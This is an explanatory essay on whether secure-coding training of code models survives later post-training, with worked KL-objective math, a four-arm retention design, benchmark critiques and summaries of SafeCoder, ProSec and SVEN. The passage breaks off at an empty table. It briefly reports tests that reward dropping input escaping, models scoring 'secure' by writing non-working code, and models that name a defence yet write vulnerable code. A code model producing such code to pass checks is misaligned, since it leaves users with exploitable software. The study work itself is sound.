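# Whether secure-coding training in code models survives later post-training

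## Secure coding as a trained behaviour and the training that follows it

Code models are large language models that write and edit programs. Developers use them through tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and some of the code the models produce has security flaws. Extra training can make these flaws rarer, but it is usually followed by other training stages aimed at helpfulness, reasoning or passing tests. Each of these stages changes the same weights, so they may erase the security gain.

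Suppose a developer asks for a Python function that puts a visitor's comment on a web page. One model answers:

```python
def show_comment(comment):
    return "<p>" + comment + "</p>"
```

Another answers:

```python
import html

def show_comment(comment):
    return "<p>" + html.escape(comment) + "</p>"
```

Both functions return the same string for the comment "Nice photo!", so both pass a unit test with that input. They behave differently when a visitor submits a comment that contains a script. The first function copies the script into the page, and the browser of every later reader runs it with that reader's permissions on the site. The second replaces the angle brackets with codes that browsers display as brackets, so readers see the script as text. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types, lists the first function's flaw as CWE-79, cross-site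 scripting.

Secure coding means giving the second kind of answer to an ordinary request that isn't malicious and may not mention security. This is different from refusal. A model should decline to write a script that steals the login cookies of a site's visitors, but declining to write the comment function would be a failure. A model can refuse every request for malware and still omit escaping from every web page it writes.

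Secure coding and refusal are also measured differently. For secure coding, researchers run a static analyser (a program that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it) or an exploit test on generated programs and report the share with a vulnerability, called the vulnerable-code rate. For refusal, they count how often a model declines. Most published "safety" scores measure refusal. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, averages six benchmarks that check whether a model refuses unsafe requests; two of the six also check that it complies with benign ones. For its 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 93.1 after the first training stage to 85.5 after the last. This is evidence about how refusal training fares under later stages, but not about the model's vulnerable-code rate. Refusal can also change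 a great deal with little effect on coding scores. Leaving the safety examples out of the first stage lowered the refusal average to 74.7, but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with unit tests, only from 86.2 to 84.5.

Pretraining does little to make a model prefer the second function. At that stage the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one) in existing text and code, and a model that does this well reproduces the patterns of its corpus roughly as often as they occur there. Public code has plenty of unescaped output, partly because tutorials leave out safeguards for brevity and prototypes are never exposed to attackers. Ordinary quality filters may not help. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix with about 83 billion tokens of GitHub code, filtered to remove repositories with fewer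 than two stars and files in which one or two words make up most of the text. The unescaped function would pass both filters in any repository with at least two stars.

Security alignment trains a code model to write vulnerable code less often in response to ordinary requests. This mostly means changing the model's default, since a model that has seen both secure and vulnerable patterns can often write the secure version, such as code that escapes user input, when the prompt asks for it. The aim is for the model to do so unasked while preserving functional correctness, meaning that the code still does what the developer wanted. Some methods do this during instruction tuning (SafeCoder), and others do it on a model that has already been instruction-tuned (ProSec). Both approaches make the secure answer more likely relative to a vulnerable one that may differ by a single function call.

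### What comes after: a current pipeline

Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining on raw text and code. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from simple instruction tuning to explicitly multi-stage systems. Few developers publish their post-training data. When the Allen Institute released Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that none of the top 50 models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard had released theirs. The institute does publish its data, so its recipes make a good worked example. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, OLMo 2 applies the same recipe to the institute's own base model, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

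| Stage | Tülu 3, 8B | of which code | Olmo 3 Think, 7B | of which code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 939,344 prompts | 142,275 | 2,268,468 examples | 669,354 |
| Preference training | 271,409 pairs | at most 14,200 prompts | 200,000 prompts | 23,384 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 prompts | none | 104,869 prompts | 23,110 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. It trains the model on requests paired with finished answers, raising the probability of each answer token given the request and the tokens before it. Instruction tuning is its most common form. The answers now come largely from other models. In Tülu 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to about 35,000 Python problems. For a large part of the code in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated up to 16 answers per problem with the reasoning model QwQ-32B and kept those that passed test cases written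 by GPT-4.1. This filter removes wrong programs but keeps vulnerable ones that work, so the training data also reflect how the answering model handles escaping.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which both recipes use, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. In Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated four answers per prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating was used as the better one, and a random lower-rated answer as the worse. None of the four criteria requires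 secure code, though a judge might lower the helpfulness rating for a missing escape. For the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues used no judge and took the better answer from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the worse from one with 0.6 billion, reasoning that the size of the quality gap matters more than the quality of either answer. The effect of this stage on security depends on whether the larger model also writes safer code, which the procedure does not establish.

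The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Tülu 3 gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and its tasks are mathematics and checkable formatting instructions, not code. Olmo 3 adds coding tasks, for which the verifier runs test cases on the model's code. Ettinger and colleagues tried both the share of tests passed and an all-or-nothing score as the reward. For the comment function, a test suite without a hostile input would give both answers the same reward.

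After release, customers often fine-tune the model again, usually with SFT on their own repositories, tickets or documentation. This training has the same objective as the first stage. The Allen Institute's open release includes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each stage, so customers can easily start from any of them.

Some models go through SFT more than once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints, reports that SFT for the Instruct variant, which answers without a reasoning chain, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples. The Instruct model then goes through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. A security gain in the Think SFT checkpoint would therefore have to survive three more stages, the first of which uses more examples than all of Tülu 3's stages combined.

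Choosing between checkpoints can also miss a loss of secure coding. Ettinger and colleagues sweep learning rates and keep the candidates that do best on their evaluation suite, in which the coding benchmarks measure whether programs pass their tests. If two candidates tied on those benchmarks but one had stopped escaping output, the coding scores would give no reason to pick the other. The wider field has a similar gap. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, reports that success rates on HumanEval have risen from single digits to over 95 per cent, and lists security among the areas where academic benchmarks and real-world deployment still diverge.

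### The objective behind the later stages

Preference training and RLVR look quite different in practice, but in their standard forms they pursue the same goal. For a request x and an answer y, let r(x,y) be the reward, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model, normally the checkpoint at which the stage began. The stage looks for the π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

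where the expectation runs over answers drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own answers: zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and larger the further they drift apart. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Lambert and colleagues write the objective down once for RLHF, with a learned reward model as r, and again for RLVR, with the verifier in its place. DPO aims at the same optimum without computing r explicitly, although the length-normalised variant in Tülu 3 departs from it somewhat.

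The problem has an exact solution. Putting both terms under one expectation gives −β times the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β))]. Dividing the denominator by its sum over all answers turns it into a probability distribution, and the whole expression becomes a constant minus β times the divergence of π from that distribution. A divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is

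π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The stage multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference model gave an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward.

For the two comment functions, write s for the secure answer and v for the vulnerable one. The rescaling cancels in the ratio:

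π*(s|x) / π*(v|x) = [π_ref(s|x) / π_ref(v|x)] · exp((r(x,s) − r(x,v))/β).

Suppose security alignment has left the odds at nine to one in favour of escaping. If later training rewards both answers equally, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay at nine to one. If it gives the vulnerable answer one point more and β is 0.5, the secure share falls from 90 per cent to about 55 per cent. If β is 0.1, the share falls below 0.1 per cent. A small but consistent difference in reward can therefore undo a large earlier gain when the penalty is weak.

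Real training stops well short of this optimum. With the Tülu 3 settings for the 8B model, a reward of 10 and a β of 0.05, the exponent between a right and a wrong answer is 200, which would eliminate wrong answers. Lambert and colleagues took their final models from before the end of each run. They also found that runs which moved further from the starting model typically had lower average benchmark scores, with one exception. The benchmarks were general and did not test for vulnerabilities, but the result suggests that skills outside the reward get worse as the distance grows.

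The KL penalty gives only limited protection to an earlier security gain. Training computes it on the current stage's prompts. If these are all mathematics problems, the penalty does not directly limit changes in how the model writes web pages, and such changes can occur because the same weights serve both tasks. The reference model also changes, because each stage measures distance from its own starting point. If preference training has already made the model's code less secure, the penalty in the next stage helps to keep it that way.

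SFT usually has no such penalty. Ettinger and colleagues also removed it from reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, arguing that this permits less restricted updates and did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation. Their algorithm still clips the size of each update, but this doesn't limit how far the model can move over thousands of updates.

### What can become of an early gain

Imagine a model whose vulnerable-code rate security alignment has cut from 40 per cent to 15. After the later stages the gain may be kept, with the rate still near 15. It may be diluted, so that the rate has crept back to 25 or 30. Or it may be reversed, with the rate at 40 again or higher. (A later stage could also lower the rate further, if its data happened to favour secure code.)

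According to the formula, the first outcome is likely when the later reward does not depend on security and the model changes little. If the two functions earn equal rewards, the odds between them stay the same, and a short run or a strong penalty limits side effects on code that the later stage does not train on.

Dilution is the natural risk of SFT because the training text comes from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues classify post-training by the source of this text, which is external in SFT and most preference training but written by the model itself in RLVR. External text can introduce behaviour that the model would rarely have produced by itself, including other programmers' flaws. If a third of the web functions in a new dataset lack escaping, the SFT loss is lowest for a model that omits escaping a third of the time, regardless of its earlier training. A brief run moves the model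 only part of the way towards that rate.

Reversing the secure behaviour requires training that consistently rewards insecure code, which an ordinary test can do by accident. Suppose the test for the comment function submits "Tom & Jerry" and expects exactly those characters between the paragraph tags. The vulnerable function passes, but the secure one fails because it returns "Tom &amp;amp; Jerry", which displays correctly in a browser but doesn't match the expected string. Reinforcement learning on that test would reward the model for dropping the escape, and the exponential in the solution would amplify the effect enough to reverse the secure behaviour.

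## How to measure whether a security gain was kept

Suppose a model's vulnerable-code rate falls after security alignment and climbs again after a later stage. Some of that climb may have nothing to do with the security alignment, because the later stage might have changed the rate of any model. Finding out takes four models that start from the same checkpoint. Two receive security alignment and two don't, and one from each pair then goes through the later stage with the same data, settings and number of steps. Here are some illustrative vulnerable-code rates:

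| | Before the later stage | After the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Without security alignment | 52% | 48% |
| With security alignment | 26% | 35% |

Security alignment cuts the rate by 26 points. A researcher who follows only the aligned model finds it at 35 per cent after the later stage, 17 points below the original 52, and reports that (52 − 35)/26, or about 65 per cent, of the gain survived. But the later stage also took the unaligned model from 52 to 48, so four of those 17 points would have come without any security alignment. Write u for the rate of the unaligned model and s for that of the aligned one, with 0 for before the stage and 1 for after. The controlled figure is then

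retention = (u₁ − s₁) / (u₀ − s₀) = (48 − 35) / (52 − 26) = 50 per cent.

The correction can also raise the retention figure. If the later stage had pushed the unaligned model up to 60 per cent, the same 35 per cent for the aligned model would mean a retention of (60 − 35)/26, or 96 per cent, while the simple ratio would still give 65. The later stage would have made both models less secure, but the aligned one would have kept nearly all of its advantage.

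Log-odds are sometimes a better scale than percentage points for measuring retention. In the formula from the previous section, a difference in reward multiplies the odds of vulnerable code by a constant. Suppose a stage multiplies them by four in both models. The unaligned model goes from 52 to about 81 per cent and the aligned one from 26 to about 58. Retention is then 88 per cent in percentage points, even though the stage had the same effect on both models, and 100 per cent in log-odds. The choice of scale matters little in the example with 48 and 35, where log-odds give 48 per cent instead of 50, but it matters more when rates are close to zero or 100 per cent.

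Retention is a ratio of two differences, so it is highly sensitive to sampling error. With 500 independent programs per model, the 95 per cent interval around the 50 per cent figure would run from roughly 24 to 76. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 programs per task from each model tested, but its significance tests group the results by task, and there are only 119 tasks.

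### Static analysers and exploit tests

A static analyser compares source code with rules for known flaws, so it can miss the same flaw in another form. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CodeQL, GitHub's analyser. One CodeQL rule looks for weak checks on web addresses by searching for a few Python operations, such as `startswith`. The rule missed slightly different checks with the same weakness and flagged a secure one.

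The errors can be large. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 per cent of samples and manual inspection found it in 74 per cent. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues ran CodeQL on 400 vulnerable and 400 secure programs. It flagged 150 of the vulnerable programs and 148 of the secure ones, which is no better than guessing.

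If an analyser flags a share t of vulnerable programs and a share f of secure ones, then

measured rate = f + (t − f) × true rate.

With the CodeQL figures from Xu and colleagues, t − f is 0.005, so a true fall from 52 to 26 per cent would appear as a fall of about a tenth of a percentage point. The detector in Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark flagged 278 of the vulnerable programs and 191 of the secure ones, so the same fall would appear as less than six points. These figures come from one dataset of short programs, and analysers may do better on complete projects.

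This affects retention less than the rates themselves. If t and f are the same for all four models, the factor t − f appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The estimate becomes noisier but not biased. The cancellation fails when training changes how the model writes its flaws. A later stage might make the model write the weak address check in a form that the CodeQL rule misses, and the measured rate would fall while the true rate stayed the same. Security alignment that uses an analyser to choose its training examples carries the same risk, so the evaluation should use a different tool.

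Exploit tests run the program and attack it, which avoids the problem of form. CWEval has 119 tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task is to write a single function, with no mention of security. One set of tests checks whether the function does its job. Another gives it hostile input and checks whether it finishes in time, reads memory outside its bounds or damages data. Every task also has two working reference solutions, one secure and one vulnerable, which show that the task can be solved either way and that the tests can distinguish them.

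*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole server applications. It combines 28 application descriptions with 14 web frameworks to get 392 tasks, and security experts wrote the exploits. Some exploits only send requests to the running application, while others inspect what it leaves behind, for instance by searching its database for badly stored passwords. In tests of models from early 2025, exploits succeeded against about half of the programs that passed the functional tests.

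A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to others, so exploit tests tend to understate the vulnerable-code rate. They also take more work to write, which is why these benchmarks have a few hundred tasks at most.

### Code that is secure because it does nothing

If the comment function from the previous section always returned an empty string, it would be useless but safe from cross-site scripting. Neither a static analyser nor an exploit test would find a vulnerability in it, so a benchmark that measures only security would count it as a success.

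CyberSecEval checks generated code for vulnerabilities but doesn't test whether it works. Its tasks come from vulnerable open-source code, and the prompt gives the model either the lines before the flaw or a summary written by another model. Missing dependencies and vague descriptions make such tests difficult. The detector also misses many flaws in these fragments. When Peng and colleagues re-ran it on the benchmark's own 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562.

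Adding a separate test of coding ability doesn't close the gap, because ordinary coding benchmarks consist mostly of algorithmic puzzles that don't involve files, databases or user input. A model could learn to fail every task that involves user input and still do well on the puzzles. Peng and colleagues think something like this may have happened to CodeLlama 7B after SafeCoder training. In SafeCoder's own evaluation, which tested security and function on separate benchmarks, the model's code became much more secure with no loss of function. On CWEval, the model did worse on both. The table gives percentages of single attempts; the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

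| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.8 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 55 |
| CodeLlama 7B with SafeCoder | 15.4 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94 | 66 | 28 | 30 |

For CodeLlama, the share of programs that work but are insecure fell by half, which sounds like a security gain. Yet the model also stopped producing half of its working programs, and those that remained were almost as likely to be vulnerable as before. If CWEval's joint score for working and secure code is the measure, this model had no gain for a later stage to erase. That is one checkpoint, and Peng and colleagues did not establish the cause. (One ProSec run, described in the next section, also combined a low vulnerable-code rate with low utility.)

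The two Gemini models show the opposite problem. The share of programs that work but are insecure hardly changed, although the newer model writes working and secure code far more often. A retention study should therefore report the joint score for all four models, together with the share of programs that work. The insecure share of working code is also useful, but it can change when a later stage teaches the model to solve harder tasks, because the additional working programs may be more or less secure than the old ones.

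### A lost default or lost knowledge

If the vulnerable-code rate rises again after a later stage, the model may have lost the ability to write the secure version, or it may still be able to but no longer do so by default. Re-testing all four models with a security reminder in the prompt helps distinguish these cases. The ability is still there if the aligned model's rate with the reminder returns to what it was with the same reminder before the later stage, but if the rate stays high, the later stage probably damaged the ability. Comparing the final model's scores with and without the reminder is not enough, because a reminder can also help a model that never had any security alignment.

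The wording of the reminder makes a large difference. Xu and colleagues tested prompts containing the task alone, the task with a general request for secure code, and the task with a short list of the weaknesses most likely to arise in it. A second language model, which saw only the task, chose the weaknesses, and a program looked up their official descriptions and remedies in the CWE catalogue. The model that wrote the code received no extra training.

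With the plain prompt, six open-weight models produced at least one working and secure program in ten attempts on 49.7 per cent of CWEval tasks. This rose to 61.9 per cent with the general request and 69.6 per cent with the specific list, while the share of tasks with at least one working program fell from 81.1 to 78.9 per cent. So the models could write secure code for many tasks where they hadn't with the plain prompt, but on almost a third of tasks they produced no working and secure program even with the specific list.

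Xu and colleagues also report much larger effects on the CyberNative dataset. The share of safe programs from six commercial models rose from 21.8 per cent with the plain prompt to 84.3 per cent with the general request and 95.4 per cent with the specific list. I would put less weight on these numbers than on the CWEval ones. Some of the CyberNative tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe function, so part of the low starting rate comes from models following instructions. The judge, a small language model fine-tuned for this kind of classification, was right about 95.5 per cent of the time on the dataset's own programs but 83.8 per cent of the time on 142 programs written by models.

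One comparison within CyberNative is still informative, because both conditions share these problems. When Xu and colleagues replaced the relevant weaknesses with random ones from the same catalogue, the safe share for four open-weight models fell from 91.2 to 44.2 per cent. When they gave only the names and numbers of the relevant weaknesses, with no advice on how to avoid them, it was still 88.0 per cent. The names contain little instruction, so the models must already have had most of the ability to write the defence, but they often failed to identify which weakness applied.

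Re-testing a model with both a general request for secure code and a prompt that names the weakness can help show what it lost in later training. If the general request restores its performance, the model has only stopped writing secure code by default. If it recovers only when the prompt names the weakness, it can still write the defence but no longer recognises when a task needs one. If it still writes vulnerable code at a high rate under both prompts, that suggests it has lost the skill itself, provided it did better on the same prompts before the later training.

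Reminders can also fail or do harm. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, a one-sentence request for secure code lowered the share of Llama 3.1 70B's single attempts that both worked and were secure from 39.6 to 36.9 per cent, mainly because fewer of its programs worked. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a study that Ilya Kabanov ran with funding from the security company Checkmarx, in which a general reminder added only one to eight points on tasks in real repositories. In several cases a model named the right defence in its planning notes but still wrote the vulnerable version. A model's ability to state a defence is therefore weaker evidence that it has kept the skill than code that passes an exploit test.

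### Variation between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce models that behave differently, because the seed sets the initial weights in pretraining and the order of examples in every stage. A retention study with one model in each cell of the four-arm table can't separate this variation from the effect of the later stage.

The best measurement of how much results vary between training runs concerns refusal, not secure coding. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. They post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples, which gave 150 models. They recorded how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to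 get around a refusal.

Two post-trained copies of the same pretrained model failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their per-prompt failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed but the data was the same, and 0.779 when the data differed too.

If secure coding behaves similarly, all four models in a retention test need to come from the same pretraining run, not just the same recipe. Otherwise the aligned and unaligned models could have different flaws from the start. Repeating the experiment on several base models would also make sense before drawing a general conclusion, since models from one pretraining run may retain a security gain better than models from another.

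Repeated post-training runs are still needed despite the correlation of 0.984. The correlation describes which prompts a model fails on, and two models can agree on that while one fails more often throughout. In the same 150 models, the post-training seed accounted for about 19 per cent of the variance in the average failure rate. Even a modest shift in that rate would change the retention figure substantially. In the worked example, a second run that ended at 39 per cent instead of 35 would cut the controlled figure from 50 per cent to (48 − 39)/26, or about 35 per cent.

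Claims about a single type of weakness are even less reliable. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective in only 67 per cent of model pairs when the post-training seed changed, and in 27 per cent when the pretraining seed changed. CWEval tests several CWEs with only one or two tasks each, so an apparent loss on one of those CWEs could easily disappear in a second run.

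### What results on released models can tell

Most published measurements of secure coding cover finished models. In the broadest recent one, Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval, without any security reminder, on 32 models from seven developers, with three successive versions from each. In every family, the newest flagship writes code that is both working and secure more often than the oldest. Even so, between 13 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the programs from the newest flagships work but fail the security test.

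Some losses don't show up in the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped passing user input to functions that execute it as code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does it again. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller current model in the study, is less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types with the highest rates. In one task, older flagships from three developers searched for the user's text literally, while the newest ones treat it as a search pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes a very long time to process. This flaw arises because the newer code does something more general, so the change may not involve forgetting a secure habit.

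Other studies give higher or lower figures, depending largely on how they choose their tasks. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that names no funder, found vulnerabilities in 23 per cent of Python programs even though the prompts asked for secure code. The researchers had chosen the 250 prompts because earlier attempts at such tasks produced flaws, and they used the analyser Semgrep both to select the prompts and to measure the results. They also found newly introduced flaws in 11 per cent of 203 tasks from real coding sessions.

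Industry-funded studies report worse results. According to Lagonsin, the four models in the Checkmarx-funded study solved 83 to 95 per cent of tasks, but only 24 to 36 per cent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports that about 55 per cent of answers were secure, almost unchanged in two years. Veracode funded and ran that test itself, using the analyser it sells, and checked the code's syntax but not whether it worked. The test covers only four weaknesses. Models pass more than 80 per cent of the tasks for SQL injection and weak cryptography, but about 15 per cent or fewer for cross-site scripting and log injection, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. I think CWEval's finding of gradual improvement is the better guide, because CWEval runs the code and covers 31 weaknesses.

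None of these studies can measure retention, because different training histories can produce the same final score. A finished model with a vulnerable-code rate of 35 per cent might have started at 52, fallen to 26 through security alignment, then risen to 35 in later post-training. Or it might have had no security alignment and stayed at 35 since the end of pretraining. Developers of closed models don't publish the intermediate checkpoints that would distinguish the two histories.

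Comparing model versions doesn't settle the question either. When Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a flaw that Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly eliminated, a later training stage may have undone the improvement, or the newer model may come from a separate pretraining run and never have had it. Santos de Moura and colleagues leave the cause of such regressions open. Almost every model they tested fails on log injection, so it is more likely that those models never improved on it, though an improvement could have appeared midway through training and vanished before release. Open checkpoints such as those of Olmo 3 let researchers test the same model before and after each stage (the section on preference training gives results), but without a security-aligned counterpart they provide data for only the top row of the four-arm table.

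## Security training during instruction tuning and after it

The models in the lower row of the four-arm table need security alignment. Developers can add it during instruction tuning, as SafeCoder does, or after all the other training stages, as ProSec and SecPI do. The timing determines how much later training the security gain has to survive. It may also affect the initial size of the gain and how much the model's other skills decline.

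### SafeCoder: security inside instruction tuning

He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, took SafeCoder's examples from commits (saved code changes) in open-source projects. A commit that fixes a security flaw provides two versions of a function that do the same job, one vulnerable and one repaired.

Commits that fix security flaws are rare. From more than 145 million commits on GitHub, He and colleagues kept those whose messages contained keywords for a particular CWE and that changed no more than 40 lines and two files, since bigger commits tend to mix fixes with other edits. About 150,000 remained. CodeQL could analyse 25,000 of the repositories, and it confirmed 1,211 fixes by reporting the flaw before the commit but not after it. Two CWEs dominated, so the researchers removed some of their examples, which left 465 covering 23 CWEs in six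 languages. Adding an older, hand-checked collection brought the total to 1,268. GPT-4 wrote requests for the mined pairs, describing what both versions of the code do without mentioning security.

The two versions share most of their code. In one pair, both generate an RSA encryption key, and they differ only in its length: 2048 bits in the secure version and 1024 in the vulnerable one. On average the changes cover about 9 per cent of the tokens. SafeCoder marks these tokens with a mask m, which is 1 where the versions differ and 0 elsewhere, and trains only on them. For a request x, a secure program s and a vulnerable program v, the two losses are

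L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(s_t | x, s_<t)

L_vul = −Σ m_t · log(1 − P(v_t | x, v_<t)),

where t runs over the tokens of the program and s_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The first is the ordinary SFT loss, restricted to the marked tokens. The second, an unlikelihood loss, grows with the probability that the model gives to the vulnerable token: it is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and 0.1 when it is 0.1. Without the mask, this second loss would also make the harmless code that both versions share less likely. In tests with StarCoder-1B, the vulnerable-code rate was 8 per cent with the full method, 13 per cent without the unlikelihood loss and 20 per cent without the masks.

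SafeCoder trains on ordinary and security data in the same stage. Each step draws an example at random from the combined data and applies the loss for that kind of example. Ordinary examples outnumber security examples by five or twelve to one, depending on the set-up. Because ordinary examples appear throughout training, the model cannot get much worse at ordinary requests without raising its training loss.

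He et al. tested six models with one to seven billion parameters on 60 coding scenarios, using CodeQL to check the generated programs for vulnerabilities. After ordinary instruction tuning, 30 to 41 per cent of programs were vulnerable, compared with 7 to 11 per cent with SafeCoder. CodeLlama 7B's score on HumanEval barely changed (36.8 per cent without SafeCoder, 35.9 with it). Ordinary tuning alone lowered every model's vulnerable-code rate by 3 to 10 percentage points, so a comparison with the pretrained models would overstate SafeCoder's effect.

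The gain was mostly limited to the types of weakness covered in the training data. On 15 scenarios with other CWEs, Mistral 7B improved by about 10 points, but StarCoder-1B got 4 points worse and the other two models hardly changed. The headline figures should be treated with caution because CodeQL was used both to select most of the training examples and to evaluate the results, and because SafeCoder did poorly on CWEval.

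### Adding security afterwards, in the manner of SVEN

SVEN, a method that Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023 for code-completion models, trains a model further on security data alone. To compare this with SafeCoder, He and colleagues took StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 after ordinary instruction tuning and gave them SVEN-style training on the security pairs that SafeCoder uses. The loss for this extra stage is

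L = L_sec + L_vul + w · L_KL.

The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned starting model, applied only to tokens outside the masks. In the RSA example, it penalizes changes to the code around the key length but not to the key length itself.

He and colleagues tried eight values of the weight w, doubling it from 0.2 to 25.6. The more secure models tended to write working code less often, and no value of w matched SafeCoder's combination of security and function.

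The two methods differ in more than their timing, so this result may not be evidence for putting security into instruction tuning. SafeCoder keeps training on ordinary instructions. The SVEN stage does not, and its KL term covers only the security programs, so it does not directly protect answers to other requests. A later security stage with ordinary instructions mixed in might have avoided the trade-off, but He and colleagues did not run one. They leave both repairing already tuned models and reinforcement learning to future work.

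### ProSec: security as the last stage

In *PROSEC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Xu and colleagues who tested security reminders, designed a method for models that have finished post-training. They raise two objections to SafeCoder. First, mining commits yields little, partly because programmers avoid most insecure code before committing. Second, adding security to a finished model would mean returning to instruction tuning and repeating every later stage, which is expensive and may lose what those stages achieved. They do not claim that later stages erase security training.

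ProSec generates its own examples, starting with coding requests that are likely to produce vulnerable code. Only about 0.7 per cent of an ordinary set of coding instructions leads a model to write code that the analyser flags. ProSec therefore uses a general language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to list situations in which each CWE tends to arise in each programming language, and to work them into ordinary coding tasks. For cross-site scripting, the result might be a request for a page that greets visitors by name. The prompt to Haiku forbids mentioning the weakness or asking for unsafe code. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 requests per CWE, grouped similar ones and kept the 2,000 most diverse, for about five dollars per CWE. These requests triggered 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones.

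The model being aligned then writes both programs in each pair. It answers a request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers. The model tries to repair each one, given a description of the flaw, and the analyser filters out any repairs it still flags. The repaired program becomes the better answer in the pair and the vulnerable program the worse one. Xu and colleagues observed that finished models can often repair vulnerabilities they introduced unprompted, which fits the idea that many models can write secure code but don't do so by default. Using the model's own code also keeps the training data close to what it would normally write.

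A simpler method would skip the repair step and pair the vulnerable answers with other answers that the analyser had passed. But such an answer may avoid the dangerous operation instead of doing it safely. For example, a model asked for a program that lists the files in a directory may write one that runs a fixed example command. An attacker cannot inject anything into that command, but training on it would not teach the model to safely handle a directory name that a user has typed.

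Training on the security pairs alone could teach the model to apply the fixes where they aren't needed. If the repaired web functions all call an escaping function, for example, the model might start to escape text that a program only prints to a terminal. To counter this, ProSec adds pairs that use the ordinary requests from which the security requests were derived. In each of these pairs, the model's normal answer is preferred to the repaired security code.

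To choose among the possible companion pairs, Xu and colleagues first train a trial copy of the model on the security pairs alone and save it every 100 steps. Across these checkpoints, they look for normal answers that become less likely as the repaired code becomes more likely. They include these answers in the final dataset because security training is most likely to damage them.

The training itself uses SimPO, a relative of DPO. For a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, the loss is

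L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Dividing by the length gives an average per token, so a longer answer does not lose merely for being longer. The constant γ sets a margin by which the better answer should lead. With the values in ProSec, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, the expression in brackets reaches zero when the better answer leads by a third of a log unit per token. For two functions of 30 tokens each, that makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the worse, and training still widens the gap from there.

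Unlike DPO, SimPO uses no reference model, so ProSec relies heavily on the companion pairs to preserve other skills. The training is also light. It runs for 400 steps on CodeLlama and uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

### How much depends on the position

Xu and colleagues tested the resulting models on 694 tasks from PurpleLlama, the Meta project that includes CyberSecEval. Their CodeLlama-7B models can be used to compare the effect of when security training happens with the effect of the data. The last column gives MXEval scores, which measure how often a model solves short programming problems in several languages.

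| Security data | Point of training | Vulnerable-code rate (%) | MXEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
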